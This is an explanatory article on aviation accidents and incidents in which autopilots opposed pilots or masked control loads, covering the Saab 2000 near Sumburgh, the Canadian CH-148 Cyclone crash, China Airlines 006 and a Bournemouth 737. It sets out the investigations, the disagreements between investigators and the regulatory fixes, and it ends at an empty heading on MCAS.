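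The commander had reasons to expect lightning to disconnect the autopilot. He had flown 4,640 hours on the Saab 340, an older and smaller type, and only 143 on the Saab 2000. Loganair's simulator training for the 340 included an exercise in which lightning knocked out both generators and the autopilot. Of 13 lightning strikes on the 340 reported to Saab, one had disconnected the autopilot and five more had caused a loss of electrical power that might have disconnected it. None of the three reports for the Saab 2000 mentioned a disconnection.

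The AAIB describes this in terms of mental models, the understanding of a system that people build from experience and training and use to operate it. The commander's model was also wrong about the trim switches. On the 340, pressing them disconnects the autopilot, and he thought they did the same on the Saab 2000. If he did press them, as he recalled, he had another reason to believe the autopilot was off.

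With the autopilot ruled out, damage was a plausible explanation for what he felt. The Saab 2000's control column has no mechanical link to the elevators, and springs supply its normal resistance. Pulling against the engaged autopilot added about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) to that resistance. Pilots seldom do this, so they are unlikely to recognise the feeling. The pilots also had to hold the column further back as the trim moved, which increased the spring force. The controls therefore became heavier and less effective at the same time, just after a lightning strike.

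The commander responded as though the elevators had failed. He told the co-pilot to select the emergency elevator trim, which he had pointed out to her before the approach as a precaution against lightning. It did nothing, because the system arms it only after detecting multiple failures. Near the bottom of the dive he asked her to separate the two control columns, a procedure for a jam. She questioned this because the controls did not seem jammed, and he separated the columns himself. The crew flew back to Aberdeen and landed with the columns still separated. Neither selecting the trim nor separating the columns could have disconnected the autopilot, but either pilot could have done so with a button on the control wheel.

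Other crews have made a similar mistake. Near Paris in November 2000, the pilots of a Fokker 100 found their control column jammed, probably by ice, and partly freed it by force. Around that time one of them engaged the autopilot, though neither remembered doing so. The ice then cleared without their knowing, and they kept pushing against the autopilot. They had the cabin crew move passengers to the front seats to help bring the nose down. They regained control when the commander moved the manual trim wheel, which disconnected the autopilot.

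In 2008, a tripped circuit breaker put out the autopilot light on a Cessna Citation approaching Edinburgh. The autopilot was probably still engaged, but the commander thought it was off and found the controls very stiff. He believed he could not safely fly slowly, so he landed at 193 knots and stopped 50 metres from the end of the runway.

### The cues the crew missed

The Saab's displays did show that the autopilot was engaged. The letters "AP" at the top of each pilot's main display stayed green, and would have turned white if the autopilot had disconnected. The autopilot's lever was also in the engaged position, but it was on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' forward view.

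A flashing "P" and "R" on the same displays showed that the pilots' inputs conflicted with the autopilot in pitch and roll. After at least ten seconds of continuous conflict, the system added a caution message, a flashing amber light and a chime. The roll caution stayed on for two and a half minutes, and the pitch caution for most of that time.

The commander did not know what the "P" meant and did not recall noticing any caution. The co-pilot remembered seeing "PB" or "PR", and wondered whether the elevators were running their pre-flight test, which the manufacturer abbreviates to PBIT. Saab's manual described the letters as signs of "mistrim" but did not mention that a pilot could cause them by overriding the autopilot. It included a checklist for the caution messages but none for the flashing letters.

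Stress probably made the cues harder to notice. The AAIB attributes the missed cautions to cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress focuses on a few prominent or expected signals and takes in mainly what fits their existing explanation. It cites a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues with 28 pilots. All had heard a landing gear warning beforehand. Half then flew an approach with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that added to their workload, and 57% of them missed the warning. All the pilots who flew without windshear noticed it. The groups were small, but the difference is large, and the Sumburgh crew had not been told to expect a mistrim warning.

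### How other airliners respond

The AAIB surveyed 22 airliner types and found that only the Saab 2000 combined three features. Force on the column did not disconnect the autopilot, the autopilot could trim against the pilot, and the trim switches on the control wheel neither trimmed the aircraft nor disconnected the autopilot. The A300 model that crashed at Nagoya and the original Fokker 70 and 100 had also combined these features, but regulators later required changes.

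| Aircraft | Force on column disconnects autopilot | Autopilot can trim against the pilot | Wheel trim switches disconnect autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab 2000 in 2014 | No | Yes | No |
| Saab 340 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fokker 70 and 100, modified | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 747, 757 and 767, one autopilot engaged | No | No | Yes |
| Boeing 777 and 787 | Yes | No, after disconnection | No |

Several manufacturers had moved towards autopilots that disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls. ATR fitted force sensors to its turboprops from 1993, because crews had overridden the autopilot on approach and the trim had then made the controls heavier. On the Boeing 737, force on the column had switched the autopilot to control wheel steering, but crews did not always recognise the change. Boeing therefore changed new 737s from January 2015 so that the force disconnected the autopilot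 instead.

According to the AAIB, an autopilot that disconnected at 25 pounds of force would have done so about 20 seconds after the lightning strike, as the aircraft climbed slowly through 2,200 feet, leaving little time for the trim to build up. If the autopilot had stayed engaged but stopped trimming against the commander, he would have had to pull 25 pounds harder than usual but could have kept control. If pressing the trim switches had disconnected the autopilot, the conflict would also have ended early, provided he was pressing them as he reported.

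Investigators could not establish why the designers had disabled the trim switches instead of letting them disconnect the autopilot. Saab and the autopilot's manufacturer each attributed the decision to the other, and neither could produce documents. Saab argued that letting the switches disconnect the autopilot would cause more accidental disconnections. It added that the outcome might have been worse if the autopilot had disconnected and left such a disoriented crew in control.

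This second argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how the pilots would have flown after an early disconnection. But they would have had an aircraft that was almost in trim and responded normally to the controls. They recovered even though they eventually took over in a steep dive with nearly full nose-down trim.

### The Swedish objection

The AAIB made five recommendations. It asked EASA, the European regulator, to require changes to the Saab 2000. It asked both EASA and the FAA to review other large aircraft and to tighten their guidance, so that a new autopilot could satisfy the rule on override only if it disconnected under significant force and did not trim against the crew.

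Sweden's accident investigation authority, SHK (2016), disagreed and had its comments appended to the report. It pointed out that the Saab 2000 was properly certified and had behaved as designed. The crew had received no alert that the autopilot had disconnected, and many warnings that conflicted with their belief that it had. The commander had also departed from normal procedure before the strike by making a radio call that was the co-pilot's job, which may have added to her stress. SHK concluded that the cause was the crew's insufficient understanding and handling of the aircraft's systems, and that the remedy was better information and training. It considered it disproportionate to modify a whole fleet on this evidence.

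Much of this is correct. The aircraft met the requirements of its time, and one press of a button would have ended the conflict. Training was also quicker to change than wiring. Loganair briefed its Saab 2000 pilots within four days, and within eight days told them to make sure the autopilot was off if the controls felt unusually heavy. It then added the situation to its simulator training. The commander's expectation about lightning came partly from a training exercise, which supports SHK's view that training mattered.

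The autopilot was properly certified, but the 1994 requirements did not cover how an autopilot without control wheel steering should respond to override, so certification does not show that this behaviour was safe. The FAA told the AAIB that the design would not meet the present rule, while EASA said it could not decide without further analysis. The autopilot behaved as designed, so no faulty component made it oppose the pilot. But that does not settle whether an autopilot should trim until the pilot's controls cannot overcome it, which was the AAIB's complaint.

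The crew's limited understanding also does not explain similar events on other aircraft types. By July 2006, Fokker 70 and 100 crews had reported at least ten occasions on which they overpowered an autopilot they had forgotten to disconnect, usually when they urgently needed manual control. The AAIB also doubted how far simulator training could change pilots' basic reactions under such stress. Research by Casner, Geven and Williams, cited by Flight Safety Australia, found that skills practised by rote do not transfer well to unfamiliar emergencies. Training might have taught the Sumburgh pilots what the "P" meant, but they would still have had to notice it.

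Proportionality is the stronger part of the Swedish argument, because it depends on the cost of the change and the number of aircraft. Saab had built only 63 Saab 2000s, 55 of which were still operational. An inexpensive change could be justified where a redesign was not.

### What the regulators changed

EASA at first agreed with part of the Swedish argument. In February 2017 it decided that some simple improvements deserved study, but that making the autopilot disconnect in response to force on the controls would be too extensive a change, according to the AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024), a record of the replies to its recommendations. Saab then redesigned the wiring so that the trim switches disconnected the autopilot. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2018-0240* (2018) required this change within 24 months or 3,000 flight hours, whichever came first. The FAA adopted the same change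 in a rule published in the Federal Register (2019).

The modified Saab 2000 therefore resembles the modified Fokkers. Fokker had received no further reports of pilots overpowering the autopilot by April 2015, which suggests that the trim switches help. Pilots naturally use them to relieve a heavy column, but not always under stress. In 2007, the crew of a Boeing 737 with a badly out-of-trim stabilizer did not use the switches until 50 seconds after pushing the column fully forward.

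EASA's wider review led to changes to another aircraft, the British BAe 146, which the AAIB's survey had not included. In February 2022 the UK Civil Aviation Authority ordered that its trim switches, too, must disconnect the autopilot. EASA found no other European design that needed modification. In December 2016 the FAA knew of no large airliner other than the Saab 2000 that lacked all the usual protections.

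Changing the guidance for new designs took longer. The FAA had accidentally limited its advice against opposing trim to autopilots that disconnect under force. In 2017 it agreed to extend the advice to other autopilots, but declined to make disconnection by force the only acceptable design because this might not be feasible on older aircraft or new versions of them. After several delays, it told the AAIB in June 2024 that it had adopted the recommendation in its final text. The FAA's revised circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), is now active and keeps the original's date.

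In May 2021 EASA told the AAIB that it had amended its own guidance. Under the amended guidance, automatic trim should no longer oppose a sustained override in a way that causes unacceptable aircraft motion, but a manufacturer may still use an alert and a crew procedure to reduce the hazard. EASA explained that some autopilots have no force sensors, and said their manufacturers must show that the alert is effective and comes early enough for a safe recovery. The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate" because the Sumburgh crew had received alerts and had not acted on them. The AAIB saw no technological need for the exception, and its recommendation to EASA was still open in July 2024.

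## A Canadian naval helicopter off Greece, 2020

On 29 April 2020, a Canadian Armed Forces CH-148 Cyclone helicopter crashed into the Ionian Sea while returning to its ship, the frigate HMCS Fredericton, killing all six people on board. Like the commander of the Saab 2000, the pilot was overriding an engaged autopilot and could not raise the nose even with the control pulled fully back. The Saab's trim had taken more than two minutes to overcome its crew's inputs, but the Cyclone's pilot lost control in a turn of less than 20 seconds because of an effect in the flight control software that the manufacturer did not know about.

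Two military investigations examined the crash. The commander of Canada's joint operations ordered a Board of Inquiry, which signed its report in November 2020. The air force's flight safety investigators took 13 months and published their findings in June 2021. Both groups blamed the software, but they judged the crew differently and disagreed about the remedy.

### The turn back to the ship

A helicopter pilot controls pitch and bank with a stick called the cyclic, which tilts the main rotor. Pulling the cyclic back raises the nose. Pedals turn the nose left or right by changing the thrust of the tail rotor. The Cyclone is fly-by-wire, meaning computers read the positions of these controls and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the rotor blades. The Cyclone's flight director could also work as an autopilot, for example by holding a set airspeed. On many aircraft, a flight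 director only displays guidance for the pilot to follow.

The helicopter, call sign Stalker 22, had been on a routine surveillance flight, and its crew planned to practise hoisting people onto the frigate's deck. According to the Government of Canada's *CH148822 Cyclone* (2021), the public summary of the flight safety report, the helicopter flew past the ship's port side from stern to bow, then turned left to fly back the other way. Once behind the ship, it began a final left turn to set up its approach. Pilots use the term "return to target" for a tight turn back towards something they have just passed.

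The Canadian Press obtained the Board's report and described the turn in Global News' *Canadian Forces pilots not warned about autopilot before deadly Cyclone crash*. The flight director was set to an airspeed of about 260 kilometres per hour (140 knots). The pilot raised the nose and used the pedals to swing the tail round, but did not press the button on the cyclic that would have switched off the flight director. As the helicopter came round, he pulled the cyclic all the way back, but the helicopter dived and hit the sea within seconds. The Board found no evidence that he had recognised the loss of control until it was too late.

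The crew had already flown one return-to-target turn, and had decoupled the flight director for it, disconnecting it from the controls. The flight safety investigators could not determine why the crew did not do so again, according to iNFOnews' *Autopilot issue contributed to naval helicopter crash that killed six* (2021). The crew may have forgotten that it was engaged or seen no need to switch it off.

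### How the nose-down command built up

The investigators named the effect the Command Model Attitude Bias Phenomenon. An aircraft's attitude is its pitch and bank, and a bias is an offset added to a value. In many fly-by-wire designs, the command model is the software that converts the pilot's stick movements into the motion the aircraft should follow. The name suggests that an offset had entered the target attitude in the Cyclone's software, although the public summary does not explain the mechanism in that detail.

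The conflict began with the flight director's setpoint, which remained at 260 kilometres per hour when the pilot pulled the nose up for the turn. In the selected mode, the flight director controlled airspeed through pitch, lowering the nose to gain speed and raising it to lose speed. Pulling the nose up would have slowed the helicopter, and AVweb, an aviation news site, suggested that the dive may have been an attempt to recover the lost airspeed. This is a guess, but it fits the mode and the direction of the bias.

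While the pilot was overriding the flight director, the software kept accumulating commands. According to the Board, the more commands he gave by hand with the flight director coupled, the more the bias grew. The flight safety investigators described narrower conditions, in which a nose-down bias developed only when the flight director was in its airspeed mode and the pilot manoeuvred in several axes at once with excessive pedal input. The public summary does not explain why the pedals mattered, and lost airspeed alone would not account for it.

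By the end of the turn, the pilot needed to raise the nose, but the bias reduced the nose-up command he could give. If a full pull on the cyclic normally commands 30° nose-up, then with a bias of 20° nose-down it commands only 10° nose-up. With a bias of 35°, it commands 5° nose-down, and the pilot cannot pull any further. These numbers are invented, but the Board described both outcomes, in which the accumulated commands either severely reduce the pilot's control or exceed it.

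According to the public summary, the response to aft cyclic was too weak to recover the helicopter "without deselection of the flight director mode". This implies that switching the mode off would have restored the pilot's control, although he would still have needed enough height to pull out of the dive.

The pilot would have had difficulty noticing the bias during most of the turn. A pilot moving the cyclic and pedals together through a fast turn has no steady reference for how far back the cyclic should be, and can offset a small bias by pulling back a little more. The Cyclone's bias presumably stayed hidden until the pilot needed a large nose-up command, much as the conflict in the earlier two-controller model stayed hidden until one side reached its limit.

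The displays indicated that the flight director was engaged, but the flight safety investigators thought that this might not have drawn the pilot's attention sufficiently. Nothing in the cockpit warned him how the software would respond to his override. The A300's crew could see the trim wheels turning, and the Saab's crew could see flashing letters. The Cyclone had no indicator for the bias in its software because nobody knew that the bias could build up.

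### How far this resembles windup

Integrator windup, in which a controller's integral term keeps growing after its actuator has reached a limit, has a similar effect. In both cases, a quantity builds up during one phase of the motion and causes trouble in the next, as happened with the cruise-control car after its hill. The Cyclone's accumulated commands caused trouble when the pilot was finishing the turn and wanted the nose to come up.

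Windup depends on a saturated actuator, however, and the public summary does not mention one. The bias grew because the pilot was overriding the flight director, so the case is more like the conflict between two controllers, in which the automation's effort grows even though its actuator is moving freely. The usual remedy for windup might therefore not have prevented the bias.

The software may not have been integrating an error. The Board describes a "feed forward look" that follows when a pilot overrides the set airspeed. Feedforward control acts on a command or a prediction instead of waiting for a measured error, so it could create an offset without integral action. The available descriptions do not settle whether the software integrated an error. In Global News' *Fix to software problem behind naval helicopter crash needed ‘forthwith’* (2021), Greg Jamieson, an industrial engineering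 professor at the University of Toronto who studies how people work with automation, said that the flight safety report treated the bias almost as a mysterious force. He also said that the public still had no engineering description of the error.

The Cyclone also had no separate trim surface moving against the pilot. On the A300 and the Saab, the trim stayed in place after disconnection, and someone had to remove it. The Cyclone's bias depended on the flight director mode, so pressing the button on the cyclic should have been enough to remove it. Disconnecting was therefore a more complete remedy than for the A310 crew at Moscow, but the Cyclone crew had much less time to do it because the helicopter was already close to the water.

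### An override nobody had tested

The Cyclone's designers assumed that a pilot would override the flight director only "momentarily". According to the Board, the design principles never allowed for a long override, so nobody tested one. Certification did not cover the effects of a long override in certain complex manoeuvres.

Pilots did not use the helicopter this way. National Defence's press release on the findings, *Flight Safety Investigation Report for Stalker 22 Accident* (2021), lists among the causal factors a common practice of overriding the controls by hand with the flight director engaged. The Board also knew that pilots sometimes did this, and found that the manuals did not explicitly tell them to switch the flight director off first. Other Cyclone crews were also flying the return-to-target turn.

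The military's own documents had a similar gap. The Cyclone's Statement of Operating Intent, which sets out how the military means to use the helicopter, did not say that crews needed to fly this manoeuvre, and no written standard procedure described it. Test programmes usually start from an aircraft's intended uses, so the turn's absence from these documents would have made it easier to omit from the tests.

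Brigadier-General John Alexander, the air force's director of flight safety, said that the manufacturer, the airworthiness authorities and aircrew had all been unaware of the phenomenon. National Defence described the conditions for it as very specific and narrow. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, thought the situation was foreseeable. She said that pilots tend to override automation without switching it off, and that instructors teach a series of such accidents from the 1990s.

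These two positions are compatible. Engineers might not have predicted that pedal input in airspeed mode would produce a nose-down bias, but they could have predicted that pilots would hold an override for longer than a moment. Testing long overrides can reveal effects that nobody predicted. Before Nagoya, Airbus had made much the same assumption about the A300-600, that overrides would be brief. The FAA's later guidance on sustained overrides did not apply to a Canadian military helicopter, and the flight safety investigators found that the Cyclone's control system met its specifications.

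The families of the dead later sued Sikorsky, the American manufacturer, partly over its testing. A US federal judge, Savage (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, quoted their allegation that Sikorsky had performed only "extremely limited tests of manual overrides". The families also alleged that Sikorsky's tests under the conditions of the accident flight had repeatedly ended in a crash, according to iNFOnews' *Families of military members killed in 2020 Cyclone helicopter crash sue manufacturer*. If this allegation is true, a suitable test before the helicopter entered service would probably have exposed the problem. By June 2020, the military had re-flown the recorded flight profile in its Cyclone simulator, according to the defence publisher Janes.

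There is also a dispute about how many other manoeuvres could produce the bias. Ella Atkins, an aeronautical engineer at the University of Michigan, thought that other aggressive manoeuvres under the same control laws would probably cause the same problem. The military replied that Sikorsky and the air force had thoroughly explored how similar problems might arise and had concluded that the helicopter was safe. Outsiders could not check either view without the engineering description that Jamieson wanted.

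### Where the two investigations differ

| | Board of Inquiry | Flight safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Consider making the flight director disengage automatically under certain conditions | Change the control laws to deal with the bias, and make the flight mode more obvious to the crew |
| Manuals and training | Five of six recommendations concern training; the manuals did not explicitly tell pilots to switch the flight director off | Amend manuals that were incomplete and may have been confusing or misleading |
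| Crew | The crew "flew well together" | Crew coordination was ineffective |

The Board praised the aircraft captain's command of the helicopter and the co-pilot's situational awareness, and found that the pilots were not distracted. The flight safety investigators noted that nobody said the pilot was overriding the flight director, and nobody questioned it. They also saw a lack of standard crew coordination in other parts of the mission.

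Both assessments could be fair. A crew can fly skilfully and cooperate well while leaving out a call that no procedure requires. If overriding the flight director was common practice, the omission may reflect the habits of Cyclone crews in general more than anything particular to these pilots. Alexander himself said the accident could have happened to any other crew on any other day.

It is also uncertain how much a spoken warning would have helped. Nobody on board knew about the bias, so a colleague who heard the pilot announce the override would have had no particular reason to object. The announcement might still have reminded the crew that the flight director was engaged and prompted them to decouple it, as they had for their earlier turn. The Board saw some value in such calls and recommended special signals for pilots to warn each other of a long override.

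The Board and the flight safety investigators disagreed most clearly about automatic disconnection. The Board wanted the military to consider a flight director that would disengage if a pilot overrode it for an extended period or in several axes at once. The investigators objected that this could be dangerous if the pilot believed the flight director was still working. They preferred to train pilots to press the disconnect button almost instantly when the helicopter did not respond as expected, and to have Sikorsky deal with the bias.

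Their objection has some force, since the Eastern Air Lines crew over the Everglades had relied on an altitude hold that was no longer active. But it applies less to a pilot making large inputs on several controls, who is unlikely to be counting on the flight director to hold a steady speed. A clear warning at disconnection would reduce the danger further.

The flight safety investigators' interim remedy, a trained reflex, was also demanding. A pilot acting on reflex does not have to work out why the helicopter is not responding, which helps when only seconds are left, but must still notice that something is wrong. The Board had found no evidence that the Cyclone's pilot noticed in time. Correcting the software would protect pilots who do not notice, which is probably the best argument for the investigators' main recommendation.

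### The software change

The military lifted its pause on Cyclone flights on 16 June 2020, seven weeks after the crash and long before it had a software fix. It had assessed the risk and taken measures to ensure crews understood the conditions that had led to the accident and how to avoid or resolve them. It also banned the return-to-target turn and added clearer warnings and limits to the helicopter's documents. By late June 2021, the fleet had flown more than 4,000 hours since the pause. Crews could therefore operate the helicopter under the new restrictions, but those hours were a poor test of the software, because crews were no longer supposed to fly the manoeuvre that had exposed the fault.

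Cummings would have stopped using the autopilot altogether until Sikorsky had fixed the problem. Jamieson wanted work on the fix to begin immediately but hesitated to call for a halt to autopilot use. Global News' *No ‘quick fix’ to software glitch in fatal Canadian Forces helicopter crash* (2021) reported that Canada's top military procurement official had warned there was no quick solution. One reason was that changes to flight control software can cause faults elsewhere in the system. The Cyclone had already had a software fault in 2017, when a helicopter suddenly dropped several hundred feet during a test flight and the military restricted certain manoeuvres.

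In December 2021, the Defence Department expected to know the scope and cost of the software fix by the following spring, according to CKPG Today's *‘Scope’ and cost of software fix to naval helicopters expected in spring* (2021). By June 2022, it had agreed on a technical solution with Sikorsky and its subcontractors. According to CTV News' *Software fix following naval helicopter crash not complete one year after report* (2022), the new software would give pilots more room to manoeuvre safely while overriding the flight director, disconnect the flight director automatically if an unsafe condition arose, and make the warnings more visible with flashing lights and changed colours and text.

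The second part adopted the Board's idea, despite the flight safety investigators' doubts. The plan did not convince Jamieson, who pointed out that the department's statement did not directly address the accumulated commands or explain how to eliminate them. As he read it, Sikorsky was adding more automation to determine when the pilot's commands should take priority, and setting the limits for such a function is very difficult. The designers would face the same trade-off as with a force threshold on an aeroplane's control column.

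His criticism may be too strict on one point. The promise of more room to manoeuvre could mean that the new software limits the bias or keeps it from reducing the pilot's authority as much. The department's wording is too general to tell. The department expected a full implementation proposal by the end of summer 2022 and intended to begin certifying the change at once. The Canadian government was to pay for it.

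When the families filed their lawsuit in July 2023, their lawyer, Stephen Raynes, said Sikorsky still had not repaired the software. Sikorsky declined to comment. The company tried to have the case dismissed in favour of a Canadian court, then tried to move it to Connecticut, where it had designed the helicopter. Judge Savage refused the move to Connecticut in March 2025, partly because Sikorsky had installed the accident helicopter's final software upgrades and completed its flight testing in Pennsylvania. Law360's case record, *Cousins et al v. Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation et al*, reported a confidential settlement on 1 July 2025. The families' claims about Sikorsky's testing therefore never went to trial, and the settlement did not reveal whether the Cyclones had received the new software.

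## Upsets where the autopilot was opposing something other than the pilot

In most of the cases so far, a pilot was pushing or pulling against an engaged autopilot. But the controller in the earlier equations responded only to the error, so the push h could also represent the effect of a failed engine. If real autopilots work this way, they should also build up a large, unnoticed effort when nobody is touching the controls, and the crew should be just as surprised when its effects appear. This happened in incidents on two Boeing aircraft, in 1985 and 2007.

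### An engine failure at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising towards Los Angeles. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer of the two engines on the right wing did not speed up with the others after an automatic thrust reduction in turbulence. It flamed out about a minute and a half later.

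The remaining engines then pushed harder on the left than on the right, which swung the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin that turns the nose, but the 747SP's autopilot did not use it. The autopilot could oppose only the roll, using the ailerons and the spoilers (panels on top of the wing), and only as much as a pilot could by turning the control wheel about 23°. A pilot could turn the wheel more than twice as far, and the captain later turned it almost 60°.

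The flight recorder shows how the autopilot used up its authority.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, captain disconnects | 64° right |

Between the first two rows, the wheel turned almost three times as far to the left, but the bank changed by only a degree. The heading had also drifted only about 4° in nearly three minutes. As in the earlier model of two opposed controllers, the output barely showed how much effort was holding it steady. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right.

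The load on the autopilot kept growing because the aircraft was slowing down, and ailerons have to move further at low speed to produce the same effect. The autopilot was holding 41,000 feet, although the recommended cruising altitude on three engines at the aircraft's weight was 37,000. The aircraft didn't have enough thrust to maintain both height and speed, so it slowed from 251 knots to 221 in about two minutes. The roll correction slowed it further because, as the NTSB noted, opposing the failed engine with roll alone made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag.

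The captain was watching the airspeed. At about 10:14:30 he took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used a control on its panel to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. He was not reacting to the roll, and the NTSB concluded that he had not noticed how steep the bank was. The first officer recalled that the aircraft had banked only "slightly" when he looked up from a radio call.

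The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds of the disconnection, which removed the remaining opposition to the roll. Six seconds later it was 59° to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. The NTSB thought the captain's actions had probably made the upset worse. The aircraft rolled through a full circle with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon, and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. Both pilots saw their attitude indicators spin and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Loads of up to five times gravity had broken off large parts of the horizontal tail, but only two people had serious injuries.

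The upset began before the autopilot was disconnected. By then, the autopilot had been at its limit for 67 seconds, and the aircraft had been banked to the right for most of that time. The autopilot had hidden the load earlier, during the two and a half minutes when it still had control authority left. During those minutes, the only signs of trouble in the cockpit were the falling airspeed and the control wheel, which was turning further and further to the left. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and pilots did not normally include it in their instrument checks. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

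Boeing's training manual had a procedure that would have revealed and removed the load. After an engine failure with the autopilot engaged, the pilot was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was approximately centred, then disengage the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. The wheel's angle showed how much the autopilot was correcting, and the rudder took over that load. The captain used no rudder before he lost control.

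The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The evidence supported this finding. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that week, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued normally. The captain of Flight 006 had more than three minutes to act.

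But this explanation barely covers the autopilot, which reached the limit of its authority without any alert that the NTSB mentions. An alert at 10:13:43 would have reached the crew while the wings were still almost level. The FAA's later "bark before bite" guidance calls for such a warning. The NTSB made no new recommendations in its report on Flight 006.

### Idle thrust on the approach to Bournemouth

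On the night of 23 September 2007, a Thomsonfly Boeing 737-300 was descending through cloud towards Bournemouth, England, with 137 people on board. The autopilot was following the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway, and the autothrottle was controlling the speed.

The AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (2009) describes how the second system stopped. The autothrottle had reduced thrust to idle to slow the aircraft, as the crew expected. It then disengaged with the thrust levers still at idle, and investigators could not determine why. A red light flashed, but neither pilot noticed it. The same light routinely flashed amber for long periods during approaches, and the AAIB thought crews had probably learned to ignore it.

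An aircraft that slows down loses lift unless its nose rises. The autopilot kept the aircraft accurately on the glideslope by raising the nose and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), trimming further nose-up as the speed fell. The aircraft was losing about one knot per second, as the crew expected while slowing to their final approach speed of 135 knots. They could not tell from the flight path or the rate of slowing whether the autothrottle was working until the aircraft slowed below 135 knots.

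The commander noticed the speed at 125 knots and took control to go around. The aircraft was at 110 knots and 1,540 feet when the thrust levers began to move forward, and the stall warning activated less than two seconds later. He applied full thrust. This pitches a 737 nose-up, as it does an A300, and he pushed the control column forward to counter it.

The autopilot had changed to control wheel steering and was not opposing him. It disengaged a few seconds later. His push at first lowered the nose from 12° to 5°. But as the engines reached full thrust, the nose rose again to 22° even with the column fully forward, steadied briefly, and then rose to 44°. The aircraft stalled, and its speed fell to 82 knots. The crew regained control after the nose dropped and they reduced thrust.

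Boeing simulated the go-around and found that balancing the aircraft took nearly all of the elevator's nose-down travel. It then changed one condition at a time to see how much spare travel the pilots would have had.

| Change in the simulation | Additional elevator travel available |
|---|---|
| Stabilizer set for the intended approach speed | 6.1° |
| Engines at the rated go-around setting of 94%, instead of 98.4% | 1.7° |

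The stabilizer's position therefore mattered more than three times as much as the excess thrust. The crew had also retracted the flaps partway during the climb, but Boeing calculated that moving the stabilizer a tenth of a degree would have offset the effect.

This conflict differed from the one in the Airbus incidents, where the stabilizer and the elevators had moved in opposite directions while the autopilot was engaged. At Bournemouth, the autopilot had set the stabilizer correctly for an aircraft flying slowly with its engines at idle. The aircraft went out of trim when the crew added thrust, so a pilot who had tested the controls a moment earlier would probably have found nothing wrong.

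The 737 crew were afterwards in much the same position as the A300 crew at Helsinki in 1989, whose autopilot had trimmed against the captain's push. Nobody had been pushing on the 737's column while its autopilot trimmed, but the 737 ended up slower than the A300, with its nose higher.

The remedy was again to trim nose-down, but the commander at Bournemouth did not consider it. The airline's drill for an approaching stall called for maximum thrust and did not mention trim. Boeing's training manual did recommend adding nose-down trim as the thrust increased, but it gave precedence to the airline's procedures if the two conflicted. The AAIB asked Boeing to make the drill clearer.

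A month later, the same aircraft's autothrottle disengaged again, but the speed fell only to 128 knots. The crew set about 75% thrust and twice trimmed slightly nose-down, and the nose never rose above 8°. Their technique probably helped, but they had also noticed the problem earlier, before the autopilot had trimmed as far. In June 2007, another 737-300 had slowed to 112 knots near Belfast in much the same way. Its crew set 96% thrust and the nose quickly rose to 22°, which suggests that the lost speed and high thrust caused the trouble at Bournemouth, rather than something peculiar to that crew or aircraft.

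### The same response to different causes

Both autopilots did what the simple controller does. On Flight 006, the failed engine tended to roll the aircraft, and the autopilot turned the wheel until the roll stopped. At Bournemouth, the loss of airspeed would have taken the aircraft below the glideslope, so the autopilot raised the nose. Neither needed to detect the cause, because an autopilot that measures only flight path or attitude responds to an error the same way whether a dead engine, lost airspeed or a pilot's push produced it. This is also the best explanation for the autopilots' behaviour at Nagoya and near Sumburgh, and it doesn't require any mechanism specifically for opposing pilots.

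The 747's autopilot was applying its correction through a servo, so when it disconnected, the crew lost help they had not known they were receiving. In the 737, the autopilot had made its correction by moving the stabilizer, and the crew had to overcome that correction when it no longer suited the aircraft.

The inference applies only to controllers that do not measure the person's effort separately, or do not use that measurement. Two incidents cannot show how every autopilot works, and some respond differently to a person, as the 737's did when the commander took over.

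Pilots also differ from a failed engine in that they may push harder when the aircraft does not respond. On Flight 006 the load grew because the aircraft slowed down, whereas the Saab's pilots pulled harder when their aircraft did not respond as they expected. A conflict between autopilot and pilot can therefore build quickly even when nothing else about the flight is changing.

The difference affects which remedy will work. Crews want an autopilot to hold the wings level after an engine failure and to stay on the glideslope as the speed changes, so designers cannot solve the problem at Nagoya simply by weakening its response to every disturbance. They can have it disconnect when a pilot applies force, but that would not have helped on Flight 006 or on the approach to Bournemouth, because nobody was pushing on the controls while the load built up.

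An indicator of how much control input the autopilot is applying, or how far it has trimmed, could help in all of these cases, but it would have to attract attention. On Flight 006, the control wheel was a large and accurate indicator of the autopilot's input, directly in front of the captain, but he missed it. Bournemouth's warning light was less informative because it showed only that the autothrottle had stopped, not what the autopilot was doing to compensate.

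A small study after the Bournemouth incident suggests how often crews miss such a light. The AAIB asked operators of Boeing 737s to search their flight data for cases in which the autothrottle disconnected without a press of the usual buttons and the warning then lasted more than nine seconds. This happened on 0.3% of flights. Some of those crews may have turned the autothrottle off themselves with another switch, whose use is not recorded. The AAIB called the study a first look and cautioned against treating its results as definitive rates, but thought they justified a much larger study.

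### How MCAS differed

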